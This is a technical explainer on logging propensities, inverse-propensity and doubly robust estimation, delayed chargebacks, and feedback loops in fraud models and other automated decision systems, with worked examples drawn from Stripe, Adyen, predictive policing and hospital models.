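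| Propensity | Work out how many similar payments each outcome represents |
| Version of the model and threshold | Separate a change in fraud from a change in the rule, or repeat a past decision |
| Outcome and the date it arrived | Distinguish a good payment from one whose chargeback is still on its way |

Logs need to include the list of available actions because an action's propensity can depend on how many there were. At Adyen, according to Vangara and Egg, contracts, card-network rules and risk checks leave between 2 and 15 possible actions for each payment. If epsilon-greedy explores 1% of the time, an action that does not look best has a propensity of 0.5% when there are two actions and 0.07% when there are 15. An analyst who guessed the number of actions could get the propensity wrong by a factor of seven.

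*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft service that records the features, action and propensity when it makes each decision and adds the reward later. It also stores the model's ID and generates its random numbers from the case's ID, so engineers can replay any past decision exactly.

The team measured how much logging errors distort estimates of a policy's performance. It took a day of data from the news site MSN, introduced one error at a time into a randomly chosen 80% of it, and trained a policy on that part. It then compared the policy's estimated performance on that part and on the remaining 20%. With a correct log, the two estimates agreed to within 5%. When overrides changed 10% of the actions but the recorded propensities stayed the same, the estimates differed by a factor of 3. Deleting readers' demographic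 details gave a factor of 2.4, and including the chosen action in the features gave the largest, 8.7. The factors would be different for payments, but the team had encountered all of these errors in practice.

The software should record the probability with which it actually took each action, after any caps and safety rules. Saco (2026) calls this the executed propensity in *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments*. Suppose the illustrative processor means to approve 5% of the payments above its threshold, but a loss cap reduces the actual rate to 2.5% while the log still shows 5%. The processor would then estimate only half of the fraud it blocks. Saco suggests grouping cases by recorded propensity and checking how often the system took the action in each group. Here, only 500 of the 20,000 payments logged at 5% would have been approved, instead of about 1,000.

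This check can miss errors when the log omits information that influenced which payments were released. Suppose that, instead of running a random test, staff phone some blocked customers and release 1,000 payments from those who sound honest, but the log does not include the calls. An analyst who estimates the propensity as the share of blocked payments that were released gets 5%, and the check passes automatically. If 200 of the released payments are fraudulent, the analyst will estimate 4,000 frauds among the blocked payments when there are really 12,000. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) shows that the usual checks cannot detect this kind of error. *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* (2018) estimates propensities from features with standard prediction models, which is reasonable only when the log contains everything that influenced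 the choice.

### Weighting outcomes by their propensity

Inverse propensity weighting counts each observed outcome 1/q times, where q is the propensity of the action that revealed it. In the 5% test, 600 of the 1,000 approved payments turn out to be fraudulent. Each counts 20 times, so the processor estimates that it blocks 12,000 fraudulent payments a month.

If there are F frauds above the threshold, each adds 1/q to the total with probability q and otherwise adds nothing. The standard error of the total is therefore √(F(1 - q)/q). With 12,000 frauds and q at 5%, the standard error is about 480, so the true number probably lies between 11,100 and 12,900. With q at 1%, the processor would find about 120 frauds and weight each by 100, and the standard error would be about 1,090.

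The estimate also shows what share of all fraudulent payments the threshold stops. If one in 200 of the 980,000 approved payments is fraudulent, 4,900 fraudulent payments get through, and the processor catches about 71% of all fraudulent payments.

The same method can value a rule that the processor has never used. Analysts keep the logged cases in which the new rule would have taken the recorded action, and calculate

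value = (1/N) × the sum of reward/q over those cases,

where N is the number of cases in the whole log. For a rule that approves everything, the random approvals contribute (400 × $20 - 600 × $200) × 20 to the sum, or -$2.24 million a month. Blocking these payments therefore saves about $2.24 million, and the evidence comes from outcomes instead of the model's own scores. Agarwal and colleagues point out that one log can evaluate a great many rules in this way, whereas a live test needs separate traffic for each.

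Pooling logs from different versions of a system can make an estimate less precise. Suppose the processor explores 1% of blocked payments in one month and 5% in the next, and the amount of fraud does not change. A simple average of the two monthly estimates has a standard error of about 600, which is worse than using the second month alone. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) gives a similar example, in which dropping one policy's data makes the estimate more precise. Weighting each monthly estimate by its precision reduces the standard error to about 440, but the processor can do this only if the log shows which version made each decision.

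### When the propensity is zero

Weighting cannot correct for outcomes that had no chance of being observed. In the exemption example, 90% of the 5,000 riskiest blocked payments are fraudulent, but these payments are exempt from testing. A 5% test of the other 15,000 finds about 375 frauds, which gives an estimate of 7,500 frauds among all blocked payments instead of 12,000. The standard error of about 380 does not account for the 4,500 frauds among the exempt payments.

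*Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) shows that this bias equals the expected reward of the actions that the old system never took. Approving the exempt payments, which are the most dangerous, would lose about $890,000, but the weighted estimate for approving them is zero, the same as for blocking them. A training method that relied on these estimates would rate the two actions equally. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) warns that such gaps in the logged actions can drastically mislead learning.

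The processor can check for gaps by adding up the weights of all approved payments. The sum should be close to the total number of payments. With the exemption, it is 995,000 out of 1,000,000, and the 0.5% shortfall is easy to overlook. Among payments above the threshold, the sum is only 15,000 out of 20,000, so the processor should run the check separately for each range of scores.

A fixed threshold without exploration is the extreme case, because every blocked payment has zero propensity for approval. According to *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026), existing estimators fail drastically on such logs. Methods that estimate the missing outcomes need assumptions about them. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022), for example, assumes that the average difference in reward between actions is constant, and acknowledges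 that this may be implausible in some applications. It is implausible for payments, because approving one instead of blocking it loses an average of $2 when the chance of fraud is 10% and $178 when it is 90%.

Another way to obtain the missing outcomes is to score payments for a while without acting on the scores. Han and colleagues did this with three models on small merchants' traffic from June 8 to August 2, 2026. Later fraud reports showed that the new model had placed 30% of the risk in its top 0.5%, compared with 17% and 7% for the other two. This design needs no weights, but it lets through all the fraud that the models would have stopped. For the illustrative processor, that would cost $2.24 million a month, 20 times as much as the 5% test.

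### Doubly robust estimation

Weighting alone ignores what the model already predicts about the payments the processor did not approve. Doubly robust estimation begins with a prediction for every payment and uses the weighted outcomes to correct it. For each payment it calculates

m + (A/q) × (Y - m),

where m is the predicted chance of fraud, A is 1 if the processor approved the payment and 0 if it did not, and Y is 1 if the payment proved fraudulent and 0 if it proved good.

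Suppose a model gives each of the 20,000 blocked payments a 70% chance of being fraudulent, which predicts 14,000 frauds in total. Among the 1,000 random approvals, it predicts 700 frauds but only 600 occur. The difference of 100, weighted by 20, takes 2,000 off the total and gives the right answer of 12,000. The standard error falls from about 480 to about 310, even though the model overstates the risk and assigns the same risk to every payment. A better model would reduce the standard error further.

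The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the predictions are right. Exempt payments have a propensity of zero, so nothing corrects their predictions and their estimates still depend entirely on the model. Saco adds two conditions for adaptive systems. The model that predicts each case must use only data from earlier cases, and the analyst must fix the sample size in advance, because the stated margins of error do not hold if the analyst stops when the result looks good.

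### Stripe's retrained fraud model

In a 2015 talk, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, and a fuller 2018 version, Michael Manapat explained how Stripe came to use these methods. In the 2018 version, which uses illustrative dates, Stripe trains a fraud model on payments from January to September 2013, validates it on October's payments, and begins blocking payments that score above 50. A year later it repeats the procedure with the same features and algorithm. The new model does much worse in validation and then in production.

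Manapat says a change in fraudsters' behaviour did not explain such a large drop. The first model had been blocking the fraud it recognised, so that fraud never produced chargebacks, and the second model had to learn mostly from fraud that the first had missed. In the illustration, a new model trained only on approved payments would have 4,900 frauds a month to learn from instead of 16,900, with none of the 12,000 that were easiest for the old model to recognise. If it then replaced the old model, some of that easy fraud would start to get through.

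The validation data had the same gap because it included only cases that the first model had let pass, so even an equally good second model would have looked worse. Manapat does not separate this effect from the real decline.

Stripe's first remedy was to approve a random 5% of the payments it would otherwise have blocked. In training and validation, it gave each of these payments a weight of 20 and each ordinary approval a weight of 1. In the illustration, the weighting restores the total of 16,900 frauds, but only 600 real examples represent the 12,000 blocked ones.

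The next step was to make the probability of approval depend on the score. A payment just above the threshold might have a 30% chance of approval, while one with a score of 100 had perhaps one chance in 1,000 or 10,000. Stripe could then explore mostly where it was least sure of the right decision. In one of Manapat's examples, a fraud with a score of 65 and a 20% chance of approval counts as five frauds, and a good payment with a lower score and a 25% chance counts as four good payments. An estimated five in nine of the payments above 50 are therefore fraudulent. Raising the threshold to 62 would approve the good payment and still block the fraud, and Stripe can calculate this without trying the new threshold.

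The steep curve also made Stripe's plot of the model's performance over a rolling 90 days fluctuate widely, because a single payment with a propensity of one in 10,000 had a weight of 10,000. In the illustration, one such fraudulent payment would nearly double the monthly estimate.

The right steepness for the curve depends on its purpose. If the processor wants to count all blocked fraud as precisely as possible on a fixed budget, it should make the propensity proportional to √(p/cost), where p is the chance of fraud and cost is the net cost of approving the payment. A payment with a 12% chance of fraud should then have only about twice the propensity of one with a 90% chance. If the processor only wants to know whether to move the threshold, it can concentrate more heavily on payments near the threshold.

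Repeated attempts also distort the estimate, because a fraudster may try a stolen card ten times in a row and these attempts are not independent. Manapat therefore recommends allowing or blocking the whole payment session. If the 12,000 frauds came from 1,200 sessions of ten attempts each, the standard error in the 5% test would be about 1,500, instead of the 480 an analyst would get by treating each attempt as independent.

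### Adyen's next generation of models

Stripe's retraining problem arose because blocked payments have no outcomes. Adyen had a related problem even though every action its system takes has an outcome. The system chooses how to submit a payment that has already passed the risk checks, and it is rewarded if the bank authorises the payment, regardless of any later chargeback.

Vangara and Egg trained a model on 180 million payments logged over 30 days. They then compared epsilon-greedy with SquareCB, which explores an action less often the worse its predicted result, and gave each version 5% of live traffic. Over four weeks, the best version of SquareCB raised authorisations by 0.1%, which they estimate at 9 million extra payments a year.

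The gain did not carry over to the next model, which performed 0.2% worse when trained on SquareCB's data than when trained on epsilon-greedy's. Vangara and Egg report that successful payments made up 87.4% of the epsilon-greedy data and 93.5% of the SquareCB data. They argue that SquareCB's better exploration left the next model too few failures to learn from and did not cover the actions as evenly as epsilon-greedy did.

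The reported rise in successes is hard to explain. A 0.1% gain would raise 87.4% only to about 87.5%. The most cautious version of SquareCB explored 1.2% of payments, so exploration could have raised the success rate by at most 1.2 percentage points, even if every one of those payments would otherwise have failed. The two figures may come from different subsets or mixes of payments.

A shortage of failures is also unlikely to be the cause, since a dataset of 180 million payments with a 6.5% failure rate would contain nearly 12 million failures. A high success rate doesn't by itself stop a model from learning which action works better for a given payment. Having enough examples of each action in each situation matters more.

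Uneven coverage is a more plausible cause. With four available actions, epsilon-greedy at 1% picks each action that does not look best 0.25% of the time. The most cautious version of SquareCB picks an action that looks ten percentage points worse than the best about 0.02% of the time, so its log would contain less than a tenth as many examples of that action. This version picks an action more often than epsilon-greedy does only when the action looks less than about 0.8 points worse than the best. If the model is wrong about an action that looks poor, SquareCB's data will do less to correct it.

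Vangara and Egg did not weight either training dataset to correct for how often the system chose each action. This may have hurt the SquareCB model more, because SquareCB's choices depended more closely on the old model's predictions. Weighting matters most when a model cannot fit every case well, because an unweighted model will then be less accurate on the rare actions. Vangara and Egg plan to try counterfactual risk minimisation, a training method that reweights logged outcomes and limits the resulting instability. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) develops this method for logs that show only the result of the chosen action. But an action chosen with a probability of 0.02% would have a weight of 5,000, so reweighting could reduce bias but add a lot of noise.

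The fall could also be partly chance, since it comes from one comparison between two trained models. Adyen could test these explanations with data it already has. It could remove failures at random from the epsilon-greedy data until 93.5% of the payments were successful, then retrain. If the model did not get worse, imbalance would not be the cause. Retraining on the SquareCB data with weights would show how much of the fall can be recovered. Until someone runs these tests, it is safest to judge an exploration method by the next model's performance as well as by the current gain.

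### Late chargebacks and false improvement

A fraud processor has a further difficulty in retraining. Chargebacks arrive late, so the newest payments always look safer than they are.

The effect is large enough to move a threshold. The table applies the delays that Han and colleagues measured to a group of payments with a true fraud rate of 10.5%. The illustrative processor should block these payments.

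| Age of the payments | Chargebacks received | Recorded fraud rate | True rate that would be recorded as 9.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 64% | 6.7% | 14.2% |
| 60 days | 85% | 9.0% | 10.7% |
| 90 days | 94% | 9.9% | 9.6% |
| 120 days | 99% | 10.4% | 9.1% |

A threshold that learned from month-old payments would settle where the true risk is about 14%, and the processor would lose about $11 on each payment it approved at that threshold. Even after 60 days, it would wrongly approve the group in the table. The faster the threshold learns, the more it relies on the newest payments, and the more lenient it becomes. Lock-in makes it stricter, but the two errors do not cancel out, because lock-in affects the payments the processor blocks and delay affects those it approves.

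More data make the problem worse. In *Drift or Immaturity?*, Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026) studied methods that automatically discard older cases when they differ from recent ones. If recent outcomes are incomplete, the two groups differ even when nothing has changed. Yin and colleagues proved that, with enough data, such methods keep only the most recent group, whose outcomes are the least complete.

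The illustrative processor has enough data for this to happen. Suppose the true fraud rate among approved payments stays at 0.5%. The recorded rate would be 0.32% for a month of payments 30 days old and 0.43% for a month of payments 60 days old. With 980,000 payments in each group, that gap is about 12 standard errors, so a drift detector would almost certainly report that fraud had fallen.

The simplest correction is to wait the same length of time for every payment. Agarwal and colleagues built a uniform waiting period into their service, because actions with quick rewards otherwise look better than they are. When they simulated early clicks for two popular articles, the policy's estimated performance in training was 1.3 times its performance in testing. Stripe left a 60-day buffer before training. A buffer of that length still misses some chargebacks, while a 120-day buffer leaves the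 processor with fraud data that is four months old.

The processor can use younger payments if it divides their recorded fraud rate by their maturity, Yin and colleagues' term for the share of outcomes that should have arrived by that age. In the table, dividing 6.7% by 0.64 restores the rate of 10.5%. The correction also applies to random approvals. After 60 days, about 512 of the 600 frauds in the 5% test would have been recorded, and weighting each by 20 would give an estimate of only 10,240. Dividing that by 0.853, the maturity at 60 days, restores the estimate of 12,000.

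For training, the processor can treat a payment without a chargeback as possibly fraudulent instead of certainly good. A payment that began with a 10.5% chance of fraud has about a 1.7% chance after 60 days without a dispute. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) notes more generally that a delay is evidence about the outcome, since someone who has not acted by day 7 is less likely to act at all.

Yin and colleagues have good evidence that correcting for maturity helps, although none of it comes from card fraud. In a preregistered study, the correction cut the error in predicted rates by 73% for small-business loans and by 91% for federal court cases. For mortgages, it cut the error by more than half after 2012, but by only 18% to 42% between 2006 and 2012, when the housing crisis changed default rates tenfold. These comparisons are with models that treated every missing outcome as final, which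 are easy to improve on.

Yin and colleagues recommend a competing-risks hazard model for this purpose. For each case age, the model estimates the chance that a case still open will reach a particular outcome in the next period. It then sums these chances up to a fixed horizon. In a payment system, the outcome would be a chargeback. The processor should first test any correction on past data, using only what it knew at the time, so the log needs to include the date each outcome arrived.

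Every version of the correction depends on how fast outcomes arrive. Solozobov warns that the correction fails if people start to report fraud faster or more slowly, or if the frauds reported early are unlike the rest. If banks began to pass on 75% of chargebacks within 30 days instead of 64%, the old correction would overstate fraud by 17%. A group with a true rate of 9% would appear to have a rate of 10.5%, and the processor would block it. The speed is hard to estimate from recent payments. In one calculation by Yin and colleagues, for a group observed for two years of a seven-year period, reaching the same precision takes 58 times as much data when the speed is unknown. Estimating the speed gave no significant gain on any of their four datasets.

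Some outcomes never arrive. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) notes that fraud labels often depend on investigators who can cover only some cases. A maturity correction cannot recover the missing outcomes, because it assumes that the oldest records are complete.

If the processor only needs to know which of two models is better, it can avoid most of this by comparing payments of the same age. Han and colleagues did so in the second stage of their trial, when the models made real decisions on randomly assigned traffic. They had only 11 to 83 days of follow-up, so many chargebacks were still missing, but the data were incomplete for the same dates for every model. The new model's chargeback rate was 28% lower than the old one's (95% interval 11% to 42%). The comparison is fair if the fraud each model misses takes equally long to come to light.

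## Detecting feedback loops that change outcomes and behaviour

Random approvals and weighting recover outcomes that the processor's decisions hid. They work because those decisions don't affect whether a card payment is fraudulent. But many automated decisions also change what happens next or what gets recorded, and in those cases a larger sample may not help.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes six kinds of feedback loop. The table sorts them into three mechanisms by whether random exploration fixes them.

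| Mechanism | Example | Kinds of loop in the review | Does random exploration cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention creates records | An insurer finds more fraud where it investigates more | Sampling and model loops | Yes, if the insurer also weights the records |
| The decision alters the outcome | A high interest rate causes the default that the bank predicted | Outcome, individual and feature loops | Only if the bank randomises the action itself, and nobody who labels the cases sees the score |
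| People change their behaviour | Fraudsters switch to payments that score below the threshold | Adversarial loops | No, because people respond to the rule as a whole |

Lock-in is also a model loop, but it arises from missing outcomes. The loops in this section can cause errors even when a system has plenty of outcomes.

### When attention creates records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced it to a model with one police officer, two regions and an urn:

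1. The urn contains red balls for region A and black balls for region B. The share of red balls is the current estimate of region A's share of crime.
2. Each day the police draw a ball, send the officer to the region of that colour, and put the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. If not, the urn stays as it was.

If crime is equally common in both regions, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting balls. If the police start with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. They could end up sending the officer to region A on four days out of five, and their records would appear to justify it.

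If the crime rates differ even slightly, the region with more crime eventually gets every patrol, but this can take a very long time. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, the chance of finding a crime is 10% in region A and 11% in region B, so a proportionate split would send about 52% of patrols to B. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, region A's share would typically take about 135,000 days, or 370 years, to fall from 50% to 40%. The runaway is a practical danger when the gap is wider, when there are many patrols a day, or when the software discards old records, since each new record then counts for more.

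In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated what would happen if the police in Oakland, California, used PredPol, a commercial system, to look for drug crime. They combined the city's crime records with a synthetic population of likely drug users based on public health surveys. According to Ensign and colleagues, as the simulated police added the crimes they found to the data, the predictions moved far from the true rate of drug crime, and the software kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods. The simulation doesn't show what any police force did.

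Ensign and colleagues used the same data in their urn model. The region with the most records had 609 past incidents, 87 times as many as a randomly chosen region with 7, but its estimated rate of drug use was only 1.6 times as high. Splitting patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would send 61% of them to the first region. Over 1,000 simulated days, in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, the model moved towards sending all patrols there.

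Crimes that residents report limit the runaway feedback, because they are recorded no matter where the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives a final share of about 66%, which is off by five percentage points instead of 39. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate and that patrols don't affect how much they report.

The correction is to draw a second ball after an officer finds a crime, and to add a new ball for that crime only if the second ball's colour differs from the first's. If 90% of patrols go to region A, this discards 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in region B, which cancels the difference in attention. In the simulations, the corrected urn settled near the true split. Filtering PredPol's inputs in the same way also brought its predictions close to the true split, although they remained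 noisy. Like inverse propensity weighting, the method corrects for uneven patrols, but it discards data. With a 90/10 patrol split and equal crime rates, it keeps only 18% of the discovered crimes.

The uncorrected urn also chooses at random every day and is designed never to stop visiting either region, so exploration isn't enough on its own. An insurer that makes 9,000 investigations in one region and 1,000 in another, with 10% fraud in both, will record 900 frauds in the first and 100 in the second. Allocating next year's investigations by these totals would repeat the 9 to 1 split, but dividing each total by the number of investigations in that region would show that the fraud rates are equal.

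Neither weighting nor dividing helps if investigators look harder in one place. If fraud is equally common in two regions, but the insurer's staff find all of it in one and half of it in the other, the corrected figures will still show a twofold difference. The insurer can check for this by having the same team re-examine a random sample of claims from both regions.

### When the decision alters the outcome

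*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that judges an applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. Similarly, if a payment processor blocks many of a small merchant's sales, the merchant may run out of cash and default on a loan, and a credit model trained on that record will treat such merchants as risky.

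*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers an artificial lung machine only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for one group of transplant patients, so they don't get the machine, and they die. After retraining, the model predicts 0% for the group. If the machines later improve, the hospital will not find out whether they could save patients in this group.

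A self-fulfilling loop like this can make a model look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that stops giving radiotherapy to the cancer patients with the shortest expected survival. Those patients have fast-growing tumours, which respond best to radiotherapy.

Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and the hospital has so far treated them all.

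| | Treats everyone | Treats only slow-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive after six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing: alive after six months | 40 | 20 |
| Chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died | 60% | 71% |

The last row is the AUC, a standard measure of how well a model separates two groups, with ties counted as half. The new policy causes 20 more deaths but raises the AUC by 11 points, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model was working better.

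Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that AUC can fall because a model is helping patients. If a hospital previously treated nobody and the model directs an effective treatment to high-risk patients, their outcomes become more like those of other patients, which lowers AUC. Good calibration can also be misleading. In a setting with a single yes-or-no feature and a uniform treatment policy before deployment, they show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes and is useless for choosing treatment.

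#### Success that looks like error

A feedback loop is self-negating when an intervention prevents the predicted outcome. Suppose 12% of the payments in a segment would be fraudulent without a call to the cardholder, and calling stops three-quarters of that fraud. The illustrative processor calls cardholders in any segment with a recorded fraud rate above 5%, and retrains on the latest month once all of that month's outcomes are known.

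The segment starts at 12%, so the processor makes the calls and records 3%. After retraining, it stops the calls, the rate returns to 12%, and the cycle repeats. If the processor retrains on its whole history instead, the estimate is steadier and more accurate, but it still settles near 5%, well below the 12% rate without calls. The processor still makes no calls in about two months out of nine. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, cites research on medical feedback loops in which retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone.

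In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues measured how much damage such loops could do in hospitals. They used records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate doctors who acted on a model's warnings, and varied how often the doctors followed the warnings and how well the treatment worked. Each mortality model had to flag 90% of the patients who died, and they measured its specificity, the share of survivors it left unflagged.

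| Scenario | Effect |
|---|---|
| The hospital retrains a mortality model once after using it | Specificity falls by 9% to 39% |
| The hospital builds a mortality model after using one for kidney injury | Specificity is 8% to 15% lower |
| The hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

If the losses in the first row are percentage points, one retraining would produce 90 to 390 more false alarms for every 1,000 survivors. The other rows matter to any organisation with several models, because acting on one model's predictions can change another model's data. Doctors who prevent kidney injury also prevent some of the deaths that would have followed, so the mortality model's data change even though nobody has acted on its predictions. Similarly, a processor's check against stolen accounts can alter the data for its card-fraud model.

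These figures come from simulations, and their wide ranges reflect assumptions about doctors' behaviour that a hospital could rarely confirm in advance. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every scenario. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals track which patients a model's predictions have affected.

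The problem also arises with deployed models. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version of a Scottish model that estimates patients' risk of emergency hospital admission. Family doctors could already see the third version's scores and might have acted on them, so the developers had to consider whether this had affected the data for the fourth.

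#### Reviewers who follow the score

Some decisions change how an event is labelled but not the event itself. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, warn that clinicians who change their decisions because of an imperfect model change the distribution of outcomes in later data. A fraud reviewer who sees the software's score can change the label by recording the software's prediction as a finding.

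Whether the error persists depends on how the reviewers use the score. Suppose 30% of the payments in a group are fraudulent but the model estimates 40%. Reviewers can establish the truth for 80% of the payments. For the other 20% they go by the score and mark 40% of them as fraud. The recorded rate is then

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 40% = 32%.

After the next retraining it is 30.4%, so the error shrinks by four-fifths each time and the loop dampens itself.

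Now suppose the software shows only a red flag, and reviewers mark every unclear flagged payment as fraud. The recorded fraud rate is 0.8 × 30% + 20%, or 44%, and it stays there as long as the software keeps flagging the group. If reviewers can't establish anything independently, their labels will confirm any score the software gives.

Sending random payments to these reviewers doesn't help if they can still see the score. The processor should hide the score for a random sample of payments, or have the reviewers record their own judgement before they see it. When the processor approves a payment, it can check the reviewer's judgement against whether a chargeback follows.

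#### Randomising the action

If the decision changes the event itself, the organisation needs outcomes both with and without the action. The processor in the phone-call example can skip the calls for a random 5% of the segment's payments. It then learns that the fraud rate is 12% without a call and 3% with one, and can base its decisions on the difference. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment, preferably trained on randomised trials. Hospitals can also use ordinary records, but only if they assume the records include everything that influenced the choice of treatment.

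A hospital often can't withhold treatment from a random group, so it may have to rely on that assumption. Skipping a phone call is easier to justify, provided the processor refunds any victims.

### When people respond to the rule

A prediction can also change the behaviour of people the system has not yet dealt with. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest route after a concert. If enough drivers take it, the route becomes congested and is no longer the fastest. The drivers create this loop without trying to deceive the app, while fraudsters who change their methods to avoid a block create the same kind of loop on purpose.

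Perdomo and colleagues call this performative prediction. When an organisation uses a model with parameters θ, people respond to it, and the organisation then sees data from a distribution D(θ) that depends on the model. Retraining finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θ), where the loss measures the size of the model's errors. Using the retrained model changes the data again, and the cycle repeats. They call a model stable if retraining on the data it has produced returns the same model.

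#### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model moves by one unit. The strong convexity γ is the least curvature of the loss, so when γ is large, the loss rises steeply as the model moves away from its best fit. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so if εβ/γ is 0.5, the distance at least halves every time.

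In the one-variable example, the model predicts a single number θ, and the outcome is always 1 + εθ. The loss is the squared error, for which β and γ are equal, so the condition is that ε must be below 1. The best prediction on the latest data is the latest outcome, so each retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. The table starts at θ = 0 and adds two rows in which people push the outcome in the opposite direction.

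| Response | After 1 retraining | 2 | 3 | 4 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | Settles at 2 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 8.13 | Grows without limit |
| -0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 | Settles at 0.67 |
| -1.5 | 1 | -0.5 | 1.75 | -1.63 | Swings ever more widely |

With no response, the outcome would be 1. A response of 0.5 doubles it, so a self-fulfilling loop can distort the outcome a great deal and still settle. A self-negating response of -0.5 dampens itself, as when some fraudsters leave a segment after the processor tightens its rule and return when the rule relaxes. But a strong self-negating response is unsafe because it makes the system overshoot by more each time.

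Retraining is less likely to settle on a stable model when decisions use a hard threshold, because a tiny change in the estimate can reverse the decision. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 when it is lower, so retraining alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also notes that some problems have no stable model.

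The formal condition is hard to apply to a real fraud model. Neural networks and decision trees don't generally have a strongly convex loss, and Perdomo and colleagues show that without one, retraining can fail to settle however weak the response. With a finite sample in each round, their guarantee requires ε to be below half of γ/β. The condition can also be stricter than necessary. In a simulation with 18,357 loan applicants, a bank retrained a logistic regression while applicants adjusted three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining failed to settle at large values of ε but settled within a few rounds at small ones, even though only one of the values tested, 0.01, was below the formal limit of about 0.02.

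#### Stable does not mean good

A stable model, meaning one that retraining no longer changes, may still be far from the best one. The best model, which Perdomo and colleagues call performatively optimal, has the lowest loss on the data it produces. They proved that the stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how fast the loss can change as the data move, so the two are close if people respond weakly. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which retraining settles on the worst possible model whenever ε is between γ/2β and γ/β. The condition for settling holds throughout that range, so meeting it doesn't ensure that the resulting model is good.

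The model with the lowest prediction error isn't necessarily desirable. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin whose bias increases with the prediction. Suppose heads would come up 60% of the time if the model predicted 50%, and each extra percentage point in the prediction adds 0.2 points to the true chance. A prediction of 62.5% is stable because it matches the true chance it produces. The prediction with the lowest squared error is 66.7%, although the true chance is then only 63.3%. Exaggerating lowers the error because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. A bank that optimised its credit model in this way could reduce its prediction errors by making risky borrowers more likely to default. The bank should therefore measure money lost and harm to customers as well as accuracy.

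Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is easier to check than optimality. An organisation can check stability by retraining one model on the data that model produced and seeing whether the result changes. To establish that a model is optimal, it would have to compare every possible model, each on its own data.

#### Why random approvals are not enough

Suppose fraudsters have left a segment because the payment processor blocks nearly all of its payments. The processor approves a random 5% and finds that only 2% of those are fraudulent. It unblocks the segment, the fraudsters return, and the fraud rate rises to 15%. The random sample accurately measured fraud among the people trying to pay at the time, but it couldn't show how the fraudsters who had left would respond to a different rule, because a 5% chance of approval was not enough to bring them back.

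The processor can learn how people respond to the rule only by changing it for a whole group and waiting. If it relaxes the block on a segment in a few randomly chosen markets and the fraud rate there stays at 2%, it has much better evidence that the segment is safe.

### The visa and childcare benefits cases

Critics have said that two European government systems contained feedback loops. There is good evidence that both systems had other serious faults, but much less evidence that either contained a loop.

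From 2015, the UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications green, amber or red, which affected how much scrutiny they received. Nationality was one of the inputs, and the department kept a list of nationalities it considered higher risk. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with help from the legal campaign group Foxglove. In August 2020, before a court had ruled, the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool and redesign it, but did not accept the allegations.

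The campaigners argued that past refusals influenced the ratings, which then led to more refusals. This is plausible because officials could check applicants with worse ratings more closely, or simply follow the ratings when deciding. Suppose 10% of applicants from each of two countries have a problem that only a close check reveals. If officials closely check 90% of applicants from the first country and 20% from the second, they will refuse 9% and 2% respectively. An official who used these refusal rates to set the next ratings would think the first country was 4.5 times as risky as the second.

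The use of nationality and the withdrawal of the tool are documented, but these facts don't establish how much the ratings changed officials' decisions, or how much the resulting refusals changed later ratings. Investigators could have measured the first effect with a random sample of applications that officials had checked equally closely, without seeing the rating. To measure the second, they would need dated versions of the list and the data behind each one.

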